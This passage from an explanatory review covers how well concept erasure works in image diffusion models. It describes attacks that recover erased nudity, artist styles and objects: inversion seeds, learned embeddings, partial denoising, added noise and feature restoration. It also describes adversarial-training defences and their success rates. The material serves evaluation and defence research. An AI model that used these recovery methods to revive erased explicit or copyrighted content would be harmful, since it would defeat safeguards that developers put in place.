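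Weng and colleagues describe the tests with seeds from unedited Stable Diffusion as black-box, because the tester finds the seed on a public stand-in and never reads the erased model's weights. The tester still needs more access than a website that only takes prompts would give, since the erased model has to accept a latent the tester chooses. With an empty prompt, the rates were 57.3% for ESD, 95.2% for UCE and 79.0% for Receler. A closer stand-in did not always work better. Replacing v1.4 with v1.5 raised the rates for ESD and Receler but lowered the rate for UCE.

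UCE redirects certain words. An empty prompt contains none of them, so the model presumably behaves almost as it did before the edit, which would explain UCE's results. When the prompt named the object, the edit took effect again and the black-box rate fell from 95.2% to 34.7%.

### A network that has learned nothing

Perhaps any network can copy pictures of churches, not just erased models. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on an untrained U-Net with random weights. After ordinary DDIM inversion, a style classifier recognised Van Gogh in 48% of the regenerated pictures, and a face recogniser identified a particular celebrity in 86%. The team's earlier method, *TINA* (2026), inverts more accurately and uses an empty prompt throughout, so the text pathway plays no part. It gave more false positives on the random network, 60% for Van Gogh and 88% for the celebrity.

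A simple case shows how a network can do this without knowing anything. Suppose it always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then only multiplies the latent by a number slightly below 1:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} .$$

The seed becomes a very faint copy of the picture, and generation scales it back to full strength, which reproduces any picture perfectly. A random network doesn't predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues observed a similar collapse in the size of its latents.

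TINA+ looks for that collapse. When a diffusion model adds noise properly, the noise replaces the picture as the picture fades, so the latent shouldn't shrink away. The check uses the latent's energy, which is the sum of the squares of its $D$ numbers. If the clean latent has energy $S_0$, the noisy latent at step $t$ should have an average energy of

$$m_t = \alpha_t S_0 + (1-\alpha_t)D,$$

with a variance of

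$$v_t = 2(1-\alpha_t)^2 D + 4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)S_0 .$$

(Xiang and colleagues write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the quantity that the DDIM formulas above call $\alpha_t$.)

With $D = 16{,}384$ and $S_0 = 12{,}000$, the expected energy at the point where $\alpha_t = 0.5$ is 6,000 + 8,192 = 14,192. The variance is 8,192 + 12,000 = 20,192, so the standard deviation is about 142. An observed energy of 13,000 is 1,192 too low, or 8.4 standard deviations. The network that always predicts zero would have an energy of 0.5 × 12,000 = 6,000, which is about 58 standard deviations too low.

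TINA+ penalises low energy during its search for the seed to steer it away from collapsed latents. The penalty starts only when the energy is more than ten standard deviations below the expected value, so the 8.4 in the example would go unpenalised. The team chose this wide margin because inversions through a properly trained model also stray somewhat from the expected energy.

With the penalty in place, no false positives remained on the random network for either Van Gogh or the celebrity. Each result comes from 50 pictures, so a true rate of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed. The control also covered only those two subjects, not nudity, for which the paper reports its highest success rates.

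TINA+ recovered nudity in 91.74% of attempts on average across eight erasure methods. The best text-based test, which searches for a prompt that brings the concept back, averaged 57.48%. The difference was largest for STEREO, an erasure method that trains against such prompts, where the rates were 97.46% and 25.35%. TINA+ also did better on average for churches (89.5% against 49.75%) and Van Gogh's style (66.8% against 46.9%). It also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After ESD had removed parachutes from PixArt, plain prompts produced one in none of 50 attempts, while TINA+ produced one in 42.

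The random network also shows a weakness in the relative distance that Rusanovsky and colleagues used. In a network that always predicts zero, the seeds of church images and everyday photographs all shrink to nearly zero. Both groups are then about equally far from random noise, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1, and an untrained network would appear to have fully retained the concept of churches.

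The energy check would catch this case, but it also measures only the size of a latent, so a latent can pass and still carry a trace of the target picture. Xiang and colleagues themselves call it a weak criterion that rules out gross failures but doesn't test whether every number in the latent behaves like noise.

### What a regenerated church shows

In these experiments, the tester starts with a picture that the erased model is supposed to be unable to produce. Weng's and Xiang's teams both generated their pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4, so they knew the original model could produce them. If the erased model reproduces a picture, the test doesn't show how much of it came from the model and how much from the starting noise.

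A plausible seed also doesn't mean that churches are likely to appear by chance. In 1,000 coin tosses, every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, but any one sequence chosen beforehand is very unlikely to come up. Similarly, every seed that leads to a church may look like ordinary noise even if such seeds make up a tiny share of the total. Erasure could have reduced that share a millionfold without changing the result of an inversion test. To estimate the share, a tester has to draw random seeds, as Komaei Koma and colleagues did when they found that erased concepts sometimes return under a new seed.

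Searching the starting noise for an erased image succeeds far less often without a picture of the target. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a search brought the concept back in about 4% of attempts, averaged over 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. The rate was 9% for objects and for nudity, and zero for painting styles. Each attempt allowed only one final image, and a longer search might well do better. Still, the gap between 4% and the 90% or more in the inversion tests suggests that much of the success in those tests depends on the target picture the tester supplies.

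Xiang and colleagues offer some evidence that the models also contribute to the recovered images. They fed the recovered seeds for four erased objects, including churches, into models edited with ESD and recorded the activations in the middle layer. The seeds themselves showed little grouping by object, but the activations formed clear groups, as one would expect if the models still had features for the erased objects. The same grouping could also arise if each seed contained a trace of the picture that was too weak to see in a plot of the seeds but strong enough to affect the activations.

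The test's success rates on erased models are easier to interpret alongside its rate on a model from which nothing has been removed. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same authors, reports that TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from the original Stable Diffusion in 76% of cases. The rate was 60–74% for seven erased models, so those erasure methods had made little difference. It was 46% for STEREO, a real reduction, though the style was still recoverable nearly half the time. For the celebrity, the rate was 100% for the original model, 96% for ESD and 94% for STEREO.

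The same paper introduces an erasure method that does pass the test, with recovery rates of 0% for Van Gogh and 6% for the celebrity. The edited model still generates unrelated pictures about as well as the original, so TINA+ evidently does not succeed on every working model. The edited model passes because the method trains it to turn partly noised pictures of the erased concept into something else, even when the prompt is empty. A model that was never trained on Van Gogh's paintings would not have learned to do this, and might reproduce one quite well.

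The main reason for caution is that a trained network might use what it has learned about edges, textures, lighting and the general shapes of buildings to rebuild a church it could not have generated on its own. This concern is reasonable because a GAN trained only on faces can reproduce recognisable cats and cars from suitable codes. As with the fine-tuning tests, the fairest control would be a model fully trained without images of the concept. A network with random weights is a poor substitute because it lacks those learned features. Until someone runs that control, an inversion test can show that an erased model copies a picture about as well as the original model does, but not whether it retains the concept.

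Someone who already has a picture gains nothing from a second copy. Photo editing is a more realistic risk. It is the usual reason for inverting a picture, and Weng and colleagues chose their test with it in mind. An erased model that can rebuild a portrait might also be able to alter it, but these experiments measured copying, so they don't show how well such alterations would work.

### How detectors affect the figures

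Nudity is usually detected with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. Xiang and colleagues found that it often flagged censored or non-explicit images, so for *VisualErase* they switched to a vision-language model that assesses the whole image for explicit nudity. TINA+ had used NudeNet to evaluate the same erasure methods. AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, trains against adversarial prompts. The prompt search in the table is the text-based test that averaged 57.48%.

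| Erasure method | Inversion, NudeNet | Inversion, vision-language judge | Prompt search, NudeNet | Prompt search, vision-language judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 86.4% | 39.0% | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| UCE | 97.5% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 7.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.4% | 44.9% | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| STEREO | 97.5% | 47.5% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| Average of eight methods | 91.7% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 7.8% |

Inversion's success rate falls by more than half under the stricter judge, so the 91.74% average should not be read as the share of pictures that a person would call explicit. The results still count against the erasure methods. By the stricter standard, inversion recovered nudity in 42.4% of cases from the original model and in 39.0% to 47.5% from the erased models, so erasure had no clear effect on this route. The original model's rate was presumably this low because many of the target pictures were not explicit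 by that standard either. A far larger share of the prompt search's apparent successes failed under the stricter judge, but a text embedding learned from pictures was a stronger text-based test. It recovered nudity from ESD in 46.5% of cases and from AdvUnlearn in 49.3%, more than inversion did, though from STEREO in only 0.7%.

Nudity detectors can produce more false positives on images from newer generators. *Text Encoder Alignment*, or *TEA* (2026), reports that NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images that unedited FLUX.1-dev produced on one set of adversarial prompts, while a vision-language judge called 11.50% of the same images unsafe. Some images that NudeNet still flagged after erasure showed clothed people, with detections on the shoulders, midriff or upper chest. The paper suggests that FLUX's higher resolution and more realistic skin may trigger a body-part detector more easily.

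Detectors can also miss the content they are meant to find. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on real images and found that it missed 21.06% and wrongly flagged only 0.11%. Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, and adds that two judges may disagree only because they use different severity cutoffs.

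False positives inflate the measured rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a detector misses 10% of churches and sees a church in 5% of pictures that have none. If 90% of the pictures contain a church, the measured rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 81.5%, which is somewhat low but roughly right. If only 2% do, the measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Detector errors can therefore make an effective erasure method look as though it leaks.

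This happened in the celebrity tests for *VisualErase*. Three text-based tests had success rates of 4%, 4% and 8% against the new method, a total of eight pictures. Xiang and colleagues looked at all eight and found that none resembled the celebrity.

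## Testing with partial images, added noise and internal features

The seeds that Rusanovsky and colleagues recovered by inversion were large enough to store a whole picture of a church, so it is hard to tell how much of each copy came from the erased model. A tester can get clearer evidence by supplying less, such as part of a picture, a rough outline, or only extra noise, and leaving the model to produce the rest. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on the same seven erasure methods. Some methods that did well on one test failed another.

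### Avoidance and destruction

An erased model given the word "church" usually draws some other coherent picture. This is weak evidence that it can no longer draw churches, because diffusion models also draw coherent pictures when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish two possible effects of erasure. In avoidance, the edit diverts the word's guidance but leaves the model able to draw churches. In destruction, the word still guides the model towards churches, but the edit has made pictures of churches unlikely under any prompt. The conference version of the paper describes destruction as reducing the concept's "unconditional likelihood", the chance that it appears without a prompt.

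Suppose the odds of a church appearing in an unprompted picture are 1 to 1,000, and the word "church" multiplies them by 10,000. The odds become 10 to 1, so about 91% of prompted pictures show a church. Avoidance might cut the multiplier to 1, which leaves churches in 0.1% of prompted pictures. Destruction might keep the multiplier but lower the unprompted odds to 1 to 1,000,000, which leaves churches in 1%. Both edits pass a test with plain prompts. But if someone finds another input that multiplies the unprompted odds by 10,000, churches return to 91% of pictures after avoidance and stay at 1% after destruction.

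Destruction is also likely to do more damage, because it changes how probable certain pictures are regardless of the prompt. Pictures that resemble churches may change too.

The seven methods in the study include UCE, which redirects the word in the cross-attention layers, and both versions of ESD, which train the model to steer away from it. The others are:

- RECE, which repeats a calculation like UCE's, each time removing embeddings that would bring the concept back
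- task vectors, which train a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then move the original's weights the opposite way
- STEREO, which searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them
- gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept.

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. The percentages in the table cover only the objects. They show how often a classifier recognised the erased object under each test and, in the last column, how often it recognised the objects that the team had not erased.

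| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing a picture after 5 steps | Finishing a picture after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
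| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

### Learned embeddings and the cost of resisting them

All seven methods look successful on plain prompts, but their results differ when tested with a learned embedding, in effect a new "word" trained on pictures of the concept. The embedding raised UCE's rate from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the original model's 78.0% on the same objects with plain prompts. Gradient ascent stayed at 0.6%.

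A learned word is better evidence than a copied picture because it can't store one particular picture. In Stable Diffusion v1 it consists of 768 numbers, compared with 16,384 for a seed latent, and it has to work from many different seeds. It might still describe a church using other things the model draws well, such as stone walls and towers. Success therefore shows that the model can draw churches when given the right description, but not that its original representation of churches survived intact.

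The methods that resisted the learned word did the most damage to images of unrelated objects. If the original model's 78.0% is a fair benchmark for those objects, UCE lowered their recognition rate by about 3 percentage points and gradient ascent lowered it by about 26, or a third. This damage could explain some of the resistance, since a model that draws everything badly will also draw churches badly, but it can't explain most of it. If gradient ascent had only cut every rate by a third, a learned word that works 71% of the time on UCE would still have worked nearly half the time.

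The ranking by resistance is almost the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy on unrelated objects. Lu and colleagues conclude on the project page for *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that robustness "comes at a cost". The size of the trade-off varies, however. The learned word worked half as often on ESD-u as on ESD-x, though their accuracy on unrelated objects differed by less than a point, which is within the margin of error. The table doesn't show how the strength of the edit affects these figures, so a milder version of gradient ascent might offer a better compromise. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also found that erasure has side effects.

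It isn't always clear what counts as damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether a developer who erases Van Gogh's style should also want to remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's. Current methods don't give developers that much control, and in the team's tests the more destructive methods affected related concepts more.

The 0.6% for gradient ascent shows only that the learned-word search failed. When the team instead used an attack that optimises the prompt, erased objects returned in 6.5% of attempts. STEREO was more vulnerable to the learned word (6.3%) than to the prompt attack (3.7%). Neither attack changes the latent, so the failure of both would be little evidence of what happens when someone supplies part of a picture.

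### Filling in and finishing a picture

To test this, the team took pictures of the erased concept, a church, blanked out a square covering about a fifth of each one, and had the models with the concept erased fill it in. The classifier recognised a church in 62–69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model. These figures mean little, because the classifier was given the whole picture and most of the church was still visible.

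The team also used CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text, to score the filled square alone. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. The standard deviations were about three points, so the scores overlap considerably. In individual pictures, the task-vector model, on which the learned word had largely failed, filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

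A model can fill a hole well without knowing much about the concept, since it can extend brushstrokes or masonry from the edge. A poor fill doesn't show that the concept is gone either, because an edit could weaken the model's ability to use the surrounding picture without removing the concept. ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent in this test, although it let the object return far more often in every other test.

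Having the erased model finish a partly denoised image is a more informative test. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with a prompt for the concept, and the erased model does the rest. The early steps mostly settle the layout, so the erased model might start from the rough outline of a church under heavy noise. When the original model ran ten steps, UCE produced the erased object in 62.1% of images. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten. Its training against hostile prompts had evidently protected it less well against latents that already contained the concept's outline, and a tester who stopped at five steps would have missed this.

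Gradient ascent reached only 3.2% after ten steps, so an outline from the original model doesn't force the object to appear. But a model that never learned about churches wouldn't be expected to have the same rate, because gradient ascent trains a model specifically to do badly on noisy pictures of churches. A model that had never seen a church might finish the outline as a passable church, or as a barn. As with inversion, the test lacks a control model trained without the concept.

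This test shows which parts of the generation process an edit has changed, though it isn't much use as an attack, since anyone who has the original model can let it finish the picture. RECE, for example, held the prompt attack to a 7.2% success rate but produced the erased object in 45.4% of pictures after ten steps of help. A developer who had tested RECE only with hostile prompts would have greatly overestimated its effect.

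### Adding noise along the way

The other tests so far all give the model some information about the concept beyond its name. In the noise test, the tester uses the ordinary prompt and adds randomness. The DDIM sampler normally adds no fresh noise after the seed latent, but a more general form of it replaces part of the predicted noise with fresh noise of size $\sigma$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma^2}\;\epsilon_\theta + \sigma\,\epsilon .$$

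Here $\hat x_0$ is the current estimate of the clean image, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction and $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise. In the earlier DDIM example, the clean estimate was 1, the predicted noise was 0.5 and $\alpha_{t-1}$ was 0.64, which gave a next value of 1.1. With $\sigma = 0.48$, the next value is 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.48$\epsilon$, or 0.98 + 0.48$\epsilon$. A draw of $\epsilon = 1$ gives 1.46 and a draw of −1 gives 0.50. Over many steps, these differences can produce quite different pictures.

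Lu and colleagues added more fresh noise than usual so that generation would stray further from the erased model's usual path. They made 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that CLIP matched best to the concept. The classifier recognised the erased object in 30.7% of the chosen pictures for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE. In some cases the extra noise brought back a church when both the learned word and the prompt attack had failed.

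Much of this effect comes from ordinary randomness. With only the usual amount of fresh noise, two standard samplers produced the object in about 20% of pictures for ESD-x, 13–14% for ESD-u and 17–18% for UCE. Without fresh noise, the rate was close to zero.

The success rate also depends on the number of tries. The 4% that Shi and colleagues reported for a noise search came from this same test, with one picture per attempt. The rate rose to 39% when they kept the best of 24. If the tries had been independent, it would have risen to about 62%, so the successes probably cluster in certain prompts and seeds.

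The paper also sketches a proof that added noise gives the concept a nonzero chance of returning. The proof assumes that some latents still lead the erased model towards the concept, but the test is meant to determine whether such latents exist. The proof also gives no lower limit on the chance, so it could be negligible.

A negative result is more useful here than in the searches, because it helps estimate how often the object appears by chance. STEREO's rate was 1.1% with 24 tries per prompt. If the tries were independent and CLIP always picked out a picture showing the object when there was one, this would correspond to about 1 picture in 2,000. This suggests that the object rarely returns by accident under the tested prompts, but a deliberate search could still succeed, as STEREO's 21.2% rate in the finishing test shows.

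### Classifier guidance and substitutes

The conference version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* adds a test with a small classifier that estimates whether a partly denoised latent contains the erased concept. At each step, the sampler moves the latent to raise this estimate. The team reports that the concept returned even in models that had resisted other tests. However, the classifier was trained on examples of the concept, so its guidance carries information about it. If the concept does not return, the cause may be a weak classifier as easily as a thorough erasure.

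Last, the team tested what a model generates in place of an erased concept. They increased the strength of each edit in stages, generated 25 images of each concept at every stage, and used CLIP to measure how far the images had moved from the original model's. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images changed steadily and often settled on one substitute. With ESD, they changed abruptly at first and then only slightly, and the results were varied, much like images generated without a prompt.

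This fits the distinction between avoidance and destruction. If the word still guides the model towards churches but churches have become unlikely, the model should produce something similar that is still likely. But the training targets could produce the same pattern. ESD builds its target from the prediction without a prompt, so varied pictures are to be expected whether or not the concept remains. A consistent substitute does not prove destruction, because avoidance can also lead to one, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. UCE can produce one by design when the developer redirects "church" to "building".

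Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. Their results support this well for UCE, ESD and RECE. Task vectors and STEREO fall between avoidance and destruction, since both resisted most but not all of the tests. Only gradient ascent gave results close to those expected from destruction in every test, and it also did the most damage to unrelated objects.

### Restoring the features that erasure weakened

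In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published SAE-Audit, which changes the activations inside the network but not the prompt, seed latent or weights. They identify internal features that respond less to a concept after erasure than before, strengthen those features in the erased model, and check whether the concept returns.

They tested four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity. The six erasure methods were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE and two newer ones, SPEED and SDErasure. To isolate each concept, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as a cat or a dog on the same city pavement. They kept a case like this only if the original model generated a cat from the cat prompt but not from the dog prompt, and the model no longer generated the cat after erasure.

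This check removed 11 of the 78 combinations because too few cases qualified. SPEED accounted for seven of them, mostly styles and copyrighted content that it had largely failed to erase. Across all combinations, the erased model still drew the concept from a plain prompt in 21% of cases. The audit's success rates exclude these simple erasure failures.

The team then used sparse autoencoders to compare the two models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on the original model alone, then used them to read both models. They ranked each feature by

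$$V = A\,(1-R).$$

The number $A$ measures how consistently the feature in the original model responds more to one prompt of a pair than to the other. It is the average difference in response divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The number $R$ is the share of the difference that remains after erasure, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

For example, a feature might respond 2.0 units more to cats than to dogs in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so $A = 4$. If the difference falls to 0.4 after erasure, $R$ is 0.2 and $V$ is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Another feature with $A = 5$ might keep 95% of its difference, giving a $V$ of 0.25, so the audit would select the first feature, which erasure weakened more.

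The selected features, each weighted by its average difference in the original model, form one direction $d$. During generation, the team adds it to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + s\,d,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. This is the same operation as moving a GAN's code along a smile direction, but it happens inside the network and at every step. The direction stays the same for all prompts and seeds. The team tested it on scenes that had played no part in choosing it.

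A strong enough disturbance might bring a concept back by accident, so the team also restored randomly chosen features with the same set of values. They counted a combination as recovered only if the concept appeared at least 20 percentage points more often with the selected features than with the random ones, and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

They ran the whole audit twice, using a different rule each time to choose which layers to change. The rates in the table are averages from the more successful run, and the last column counts combinations recovered in either run.

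| Type of concept | Original model | Selected features restored | Random features restored | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100% | 68% | 4% | 21 of 23 |
| Nudity | 91% | 66% | 5% | 5 of 5 |
| Painting styles | 71% | 24% | 1% | 5 of 19 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 94% | 17% | 1% | 9 of 20 |

The audit recovered objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles and copyrighted content in 14 of 39. These counts are generous because they include a success in either of two runs, which separately recovered 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations. Both failures with objects involved ESD-u, which leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. Overall, the audit recovered 5 of 13 combinations with ESD-u and 35 of 54 with the other methods, which all edited only those layers.

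In the less successful run, restoring features whose response had survived erasure brought the concept back in 4% of cases, compared with 22% for the weakened features. The choice of features therefore matters, but the team's ranking is not clearly the best. A rule borrowed from SAeUron, a method that suppresses concepts through similar features, recovered copyrighted content slightly more often.

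### Fragments that count as recoveries

The detection rates overstate some of the recoveries. In the more successful run, the detector found a bicycle in every picture for all five erasure methods tested on that concept. But bicycle frames filled the pictures and displaced the person the prompt asked for, who appeared in only 1% of them. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 passed an automatic test of whether the scene survived. In failed attempts, the same technique produced cat fur without a cat, or buildings with the boxy shape of a truck.

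All five recovered styles were Georges Seurat's, and they may reflect his dots more than the rest of his style. When the team added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's possible labels, the success rate fell from 94% to 19% for ESD-x, but only from 88% to 75% for the original model's pictures.

Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory because they had seen some test results before they settled every design choice. They later rebuilt the audit for cats erased with UCE and fixed the procedure before generating any pictures of six new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the selected features and in none with the random ones, a gain of 14.6 percentage points that fell short of their threshold of 20. It found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 pictures from the same prompts, so the selected features restored about a third of the original rate.

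Three raters judged a sample for the same combination more favourably. They looked at 20 pictures of each kind and recognised a cat in 12 with the selected features, 2 with random features and 18 from the original model. In 10 of the 12, the rest of the scene also matched the prompt.

A small trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer transformer-based generator, gave weaker results. After the team erased a dog breed, the detector found it in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected features and 8 of 48 with random ones. The two counts are too close to show much.

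### How much the direction supplies

Getting a cat image from the erased model doesn't prove that the model had kept its ability to draw cats. Shi and colleagues warn that both the sparse autoencoder and the direction carry information about the concept from the original model. Erasure may have weakened an ability that the direction strengthens again, or the direction may bypass the edited layers. The model may also have built the cat from the information supplied, much as it might rebuild a church from an inverted seed.

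In one check, the team applied an early version of the cat direction for ESD-x to prompts for dogs. A cat appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 for random features and 2 for the erased model alone. Only 20 pictures still showed the dog. On prompts for trucks, 5 of 40 pictures contained a cat. The direction can therefore add a cat when the prompt doesn't mention one, especially if the prompt is for a similar animal.

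The direction still contains much less information than an inverted seed. It is the same for every picture and every position in the picture, so it can't specify where a cat's ears go. When a complete cat appears in the right scene, the erased model must have arranged the parts. If it failed to arrange them, one would expect results like the fur and bicycle frames. Testing a model trained without cats would show how much of this arranging depends on having learned about cats, but the audit didn't include this control.

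A failed audit is even harder to interpret, because another method may still recover the concept. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the selected features recovered none of 14 combinations. A simpler direction, the average difference between the original model's activations for the paired prompts, recovered 9 of them at the same layers. For Monet's style after ESD-u, this direction succeeded in 88% of cases and the selected features in none. The resulting pictures had Monet's brushwork but not his composition, so the model could still reproduce part of his style.

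Tests that supply more information recovered the concept even more often. A learned embedding recovered it in 56 of the 67 combinations. It recovered Van Gogh's style after ESD-x every time, although copying the original model's activations into some of the tested layers at every step had failed. The paper concludes that a failure at particular layers is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

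## Training erasure to withstand a search

Developers usually erase a concept using ordinary prompts, and testers then bring it back with unusual inputs. Adversarial training makes the tester's search part of the erasure. An inner step searches for the input that best revives the concept in the current model, and an outer step changes the weights so that this input fails, without degrading other images. The two steps alternate because each change to the weights may create a new weakness.

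Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write this as a two-level problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{keep}}(\theta), \qquad c^* = \arg\min_{c'}\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c').$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c^*$ for the input that the inner step finds. The attack loss is low when an input makes the edited model predict the same noise as the original model does for "church". The erasure loss is low when the edited model, given that input, predicts ESD's target. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises any change in the model's predictions for ordinary prompts.

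This training protects only against the kinds of input that the inner step can find. In the two-number example for UCE, the edited row (1, 2) gives "church" (1, 0) a value of 1, the same as "building". Suppose the inner step may shift each number in the embedding by up to 0.1. It finds (1.1, 0.1), where the value is 1.3. The outer step must keep the value of "bridge" (0, 1) at 2, so it can change only the row's first number. Lowering that number to 0.73 brings the value at (1.1, 0.1) back to 1.

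The embedding (0, 2) still has the value 4, which "church" had before the edit. It lies far outside the search range, and its value depends entirely on the same number that "bridge" depends on. A wider search would find it, but the developer would then have to choose between leaving this way to recover "church" and worsening the model's output for "bridge".

### Searching over text

Each training update needs a new search, so the search has to be fast. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, found that a small change to the text embedding at a single denoising step can revive an erased concept. Their method, RACE, therefore searches one step at a time, then trains the U-Net to match ESD's target for the altered embedding.

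RACE was tested on Stable Diffusion against a white-box attack that optimises the prompt. Compared with plain ESD, it reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 38% for churches, from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh's style and from 80% to 47% for nudity. The reductions were smaller for broader concepts, from 79% to 68% for violence and from 85% to 80% for illegal acts.

Image quality fell substantially for everything except Van Gogh's style. FID rose from 19.7 to 23.9 after churches were erased and from 18.9 to 25.2 after nudity was erased. Erasing the region around a word also affects neighbouring concepts. With parachutes erased, a classifier recognised other objects in 41% of images, compared with 57% under plain ESD. Kim and colleagues tried limiting how much the weights could change, but this removed almost half of the protection against nudity and lowered FID only to 24.4.

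Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they combined ESD with adversarial training in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.4. For nudity, attack success fell from 73.2% to 43.5%, but FID rose from 18.2 to 26.5. They then added the term that protects ordinary prompts, using 243 simple descriptions of everyday objects. FID improved to 19.9, but attack success rose to 64.8%.

AdvUnlearn addresses this by training the text encoder instead of the U-Net. With the same protective term, attack success fell to 21.1%, with an FID of 19.3. When the erased concept was churches, attack success fell from 60% under ESD to 6%, and for Van Gogh's style it fell from 36% to 2%. The protective term is needed because plain ESD on the text encoder cut attack success to 3.5% but badly degraded the images, with an FID of 59.1.

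The results were worse against a learned embedding, which brought back churches in 36% of attempts, Van Gogh's style in 28% and nudity in 39.4%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learned embedding can also represent objects the model has never encountered. Even so, the 6% for churches applies to only one kind of text attack.

Receler and STEREO also train against hostile text but change other parts of the model. According to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Receler inserts small adapters after the cross-attention layers. It trains them against adversarial prompts while trying to confine the erasure to the parts of the image that show the concept. In Weng and colleagues' tests, this training gave Receler some protection from learned embeddings.

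STEREO separates the search and the erasure into two stages. In Li and colleagues' tests on six concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a white-box prompt attack succeeded 24.8% of the time against STEREO and 58.1% against ESD. The score for how well ordinary pictures match their prompts fell from 25.8 in the unedited model to 24.7, about the same loss as with ESD.

### Moving the embeddings without a search

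Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, dispensed with the inner search. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), gives the text encoder a new output for each of several thousand unsafe prompts. It takes the safe prompt whose embedding $s^*$ is least similar to the unsafe one, then subtracts some of the concept's own direction $n$:

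$$t = s^* - \lambda\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}.$$

The method was also applied to Van Gogh's style. If the direction for "Van Gogh" is (1, 0), the safe embedding is (0.3, 1) and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the new target is (−0.5, 1), which points slightly away from Van Gogh. Two other losses keep the embeddings of safe prompts near their original positions and align the concept's name with an empty prompt. Training the encoder for Stable Diffusion v1.5 took about 90 seconds.

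In the paper's main result, the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion v1.5 fell from 78.0% to 0.52%, averaged over four sets of hostile prompts in a black-box test. AdvUnlearn scored 1.44% in the same test. On FLUX.1, the abstract gives a rate of 9.47%, but the four rates in the paper's table average 8.9%, down from 56.4%.

White-box attacks succeeded more often, averaging 6.5% against Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the strongest, which optimises the prompt, succeeded 18.3% of the time. That attack succeeded 19.7% of the time against AdvUnlearn, so the two methods are nearly level against it. The table compares the results for nudity under this type of attack. The FID scores come from different sets of pictures, so they are comparable only within a row.

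| Method | Starting point | Attack success before | Attack success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Stable Diffusion with ESD | 80% | 47% | 18.9 | 25.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ESD | 73.2% | 21.1% | 18.2 | 19.3 |
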